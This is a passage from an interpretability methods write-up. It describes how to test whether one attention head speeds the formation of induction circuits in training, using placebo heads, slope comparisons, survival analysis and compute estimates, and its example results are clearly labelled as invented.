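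The unrelated heads come from the remaining seven. The researcher excludes any that attend strongly to the previous token, and any whose removal at the transition harms accuracy on repeated strings much more than it harms predictions on ordinary text. The second test matters because Singh and colleagues found layer-1 heads that seemed to help with copying. Excluding every head whose removal does harm would leave only idle heads, which make weak placebos. The researcher then picks four placebos at random from the heads that pass both tests, or uses all of them if there are fewer than four. The researcher should also report how far each head's weights moved in the untouched run, so that readers can see whether slowing that head prevented much learning.

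Choosing heads and measuring the effect require separate test sequences. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used one set of prompts to choose the heads, a second to check the choice, a third to construct replacement outputs and a fourth to measure the effect.

### Random draws, and how few there are

Huang compared five chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of five. Each set had as many heads from each layer as the original, none of the chosen heads, and no head twice. If k of B random sets have an effect at least as large as the chosen heads, the p-value is

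p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

None of the 1,000 sets did, so p was (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001. The added 1s count the chosen set as one of the possible draws, so p can never be zero.

Huang could draw from 84 × 11 × 11 = 10,164 placebo sets, because each layer had twelve heads and three of the chosen heads were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. A single head in a layer of eight has only seven possible replacements. Even if slowing it causes a longer delay than slowing any of them, p is 1/8, or 0.125, and with four placebos it is 0.2. Drawing the same seven heads repeatedly would not lower p.

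More seeds help. If the target were no different from the four unrelated heads, it would have the largest effect in one seed out of five on average, and the probability of this happening in at least eight of twelve seeds would be about 0.0006. This calculation treats the five heads as interchangeable apart from the role under test, so the researcher has to exclude heads carefully and report how much each would have learned.

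Huang could also reuse the measured effect of removing each head separately, so the 1,000 draws required no further computation. In a freezing experiment, every new placebo needs its own training run.

### From transition times to a difference in slope

Since the interventions begin at the branch, only the time after it can stretch. Let R be the number of steps from the branch to the transition. For each seed and arm, the researcher fits a line to ln R against ln m that passes through the untouched run:

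slope = Σ ln m · ln(R_m/R₁) / Σ (ln m)²

The sums include m = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, but not the full freeze. Branching halfway to the transition hardly changes the predicted slope. With that branch point, slowing one weight in the two-weight model to a quarter of its normal rate multiplies R by 1.95 instead of 2.

The main result is the target's slope minus the average slope of the unrelated heads in the same seed. R₁, the time in the untouched run, cancels out of this difference. The researcher then averages the difference over the twelve seeds and calculates a 95% interval for that mean. Runs with the same seed share a history up to the branch, so treating all 348 runs as independent would make the interval too narrow.

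The whole-network arm should run first because the predictions for the target depend on its slope. If the previous-token step is one of three equally important parts, the target's slope should be about a third of the whole network's. If harm is spread evenly over all the weights, it should be about a forty-eighth. The researcher registers both predictions before starting the other arms.

To include censored runs, the researcher can use survival analysis, the branch of statistics for trials that end while some patients are still alive. A suitable model here is

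ln R = c + slope · ln m + σ · ε

where c is a constant for each seed, ε is random variation and σ is its size. For a run with a known transition, the fit uses the probability density at R. For one that ended after C steps without a transition, it uses the probability that R exceeds C. Statisticians call this an accelerated failure time model, and it suits the question because it assumes that slowing a component stretches the waiting time by a constant factor.

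The model also assumes that every run would eventually form the circuit. When a rival solution can prevent that, the researcher should separately report the share of runs that formed the circuit. For the frozen arms, a Kaplan–Meier curve is more useful than a slope. It shows the estimated share of runs still without the circuit at each step, and it includes censored runs until they end.

### An invented example

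All the results in this example are invented. In the twelve untouched networks, induction appears about 3,000 steps after the branch, and the sham runs match them exactly. No run goes beyond 30,000 steps after the branch. The table gives the number of steps from the branch to the transition, as a geometric mean for m above 0 and a median for m = 0.

| Arm | m = 0.5 | m = 0.25 | m = 0.1 | m = 0 | Slope |
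|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target head | 3,600 | 4,290 | 5,460 | Over 30,000 | −0.26 |
| Unrelated heads | 3,030 | 3,090 | 3,150 | 3,300 | −0.02 |
| Random weights | 3,060 | 3,120 | 3,210 | 3,300 | −0.03 |
| Whole network | 5,600 | 10,400 | 23,800 | – | −0.90 |

For the target, the three values of ln(R_m/R₁) are 0.182, 0.358 and 0.599. The corresponding values of ln m are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.303, so the slope is −2.00/7.70 = −0.26.

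The researcher had used the whole-network slope of −0.90 to predict a target slope of −0.30 if the head supplies one of three equal parts, −0.45 if it supplies one of two, and −0.02 if harm is spread evenly. The 95% interval for the measured slope, −0.37 to −0.15, includes only −0.30. This result does not prove that the circuit has three parts, since unequal parts could give the same slope.

On average, the target's slope is 0.24 steeper than the unrelated heads' slopes. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.33 for this difference. General harm of the kind the placebos measure therefore cannot explain the delay. The target also has the steepest slope of the five heads in ten of the twelve seeds, which would happen by chance about five times in a million. On ordinary text, slowing the target delays progress no more than slowing an unrelated head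 does.

The slopes of all the parts should roughly add up to the whole network's slope, and these slopes are consistent with that. The target and seven heads with slopes like the placebos' account for −0.40, which leaves −0.50 for layer 2, the feed-forward parts and the embeddings. That is enough for two more parts about as important as the target.

When the target head is frozen, seven of the twelve networks fail to form the circuit in time and five succeed. All 48 runs with an unrelated head frozen succeed. When the researcher removes the frozen target from the five successful networks after the transition, induction still works, and another layer-1 head now attends to the previous token. The target therefore has a specific role in how quickly the circuit forms, but induction does not strictly need it.

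### Reading other patterns of results

| Target head | Unrelated heads | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steep slope, close to the prediction | Nearly flat | Specific role |
| Steep slope | Equally steep | General harm |
| Flat, even when frozen | Flat | Redundancy, or no role |
| Fewer runs form the circuit as m falls | Nearly all runs form it | Competition, which a rival solution is winning |
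| Earlier transition | No change | Competition, in which the target also served the rival |
| Steep slope | One equally steep, the rest flat | Ambiguous |
| Steep slope, but ordinary text is delayed as much | Nearly flat | Ambiguous |
| Flat down to m = 0.1, long delay when frozen | Flat | Ambiguous |

The researcher can distinguish redundant heads from heads with no role by slowing all the heads that attend to the previous token together, with an equally large group of other heads as the placebo. In Spectral Probe-Circuits, removing any one of four heads from a trained model lowered its accuracy on the retrieval task from 84% to between 60% and 83%, but removing all four lowered it to 15%.

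Each ambiguous pattern needs a different follow-up. If one placebo head has as steep a slope as the target head, it may belong to the circuit, for example by helping with copying. The researcher should examine what it does but keep it in the main analysis, because dropping a placebo after seeing its result would bias the comparison.

If freezing the target also delays learning on ordinary text, the target may be important for everything the network learns. Huang had a similar problem. Removing the five chosen heads harmed copying far more than removing random ones did, but the chosen heads also mattered for arithmetic. The evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak at first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). In a freezing experiment, measuring transition times for several unrelated abilities would help determine whether the target is important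 for one ability or for learning in general.

If a head affects circuit formation only when frozen, it may need to learn very little, or its fixed output may be interfering with the circuit's formation. Removing the head at the branch instead of freezing it distinguishes these explanations. If the circuit then forms on time, the frozen output was causing the delay.

A steeper slope for the target than for the whole network would also be a warning sign. The slopes of the parts add up to the slope of the whole network, so slowing some other part must then bring the transition forward. In that case, the target's delay could come from upsetting the balance between parts that normally learn at the same speed.

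### What it would cost

In the invented example, the runs total about 1.8 million training steps, as many as 300 untouched runs would need to reach the transition. At ten steps per second, that takes 50 hours on one graphics card. The whole-network arm and the frozen target together use more than two-fifths of that time because their runs are the longest. The pilot adds 60 short runs if it uses three seeds and four checkpoints.

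A smaller version could use only m = 0.25, with the untouched network, the target, four unrelated heads and the whole network. That takes seven runs per seed, or 84 for twelve seeds. This version can still test whether the target differs from the placebos and whether the delay is roughly as long as predicted, but it cannot show the shape of the curve.

The experiment is feasible on larger models because induction heads form early in training. In Xu's three models, at least three strong induction heads were present after about 6, 20 and 23 billion tokens, between 0.4% and 2% of training. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with a billion weights needs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to reach 6 billion tokens. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 26 hours, and 84 such runs would take around 2,200 hours. That is expensive but possible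 for a university group. It is unrealistic for the largest models, because if each run used 1% of the full training budget, 84 runs would use 84% of it.

Using the Pythia models would take less compute, because a researcher could branch from existing checkpoints instead of training every network from the beginning. Checkpoints are available for ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. If the optimiser's running averages are not available, the untouched arm has to restart without them too, so that the restart disturbs every arm in the same way.

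In a model with hundreds of heads, slowing one will often have no visible effect because others can take over. The target then has to be a group of heads, and each placebo has to be a group with the same number of heads from each layer as the target. There are far more such groups than a researcher could test, so the smallest p-value the experiment can reach is limited by the number of training runs the researcher can do, not by the number of heads. With a single seed, reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 placebo groups, each with its own training run.
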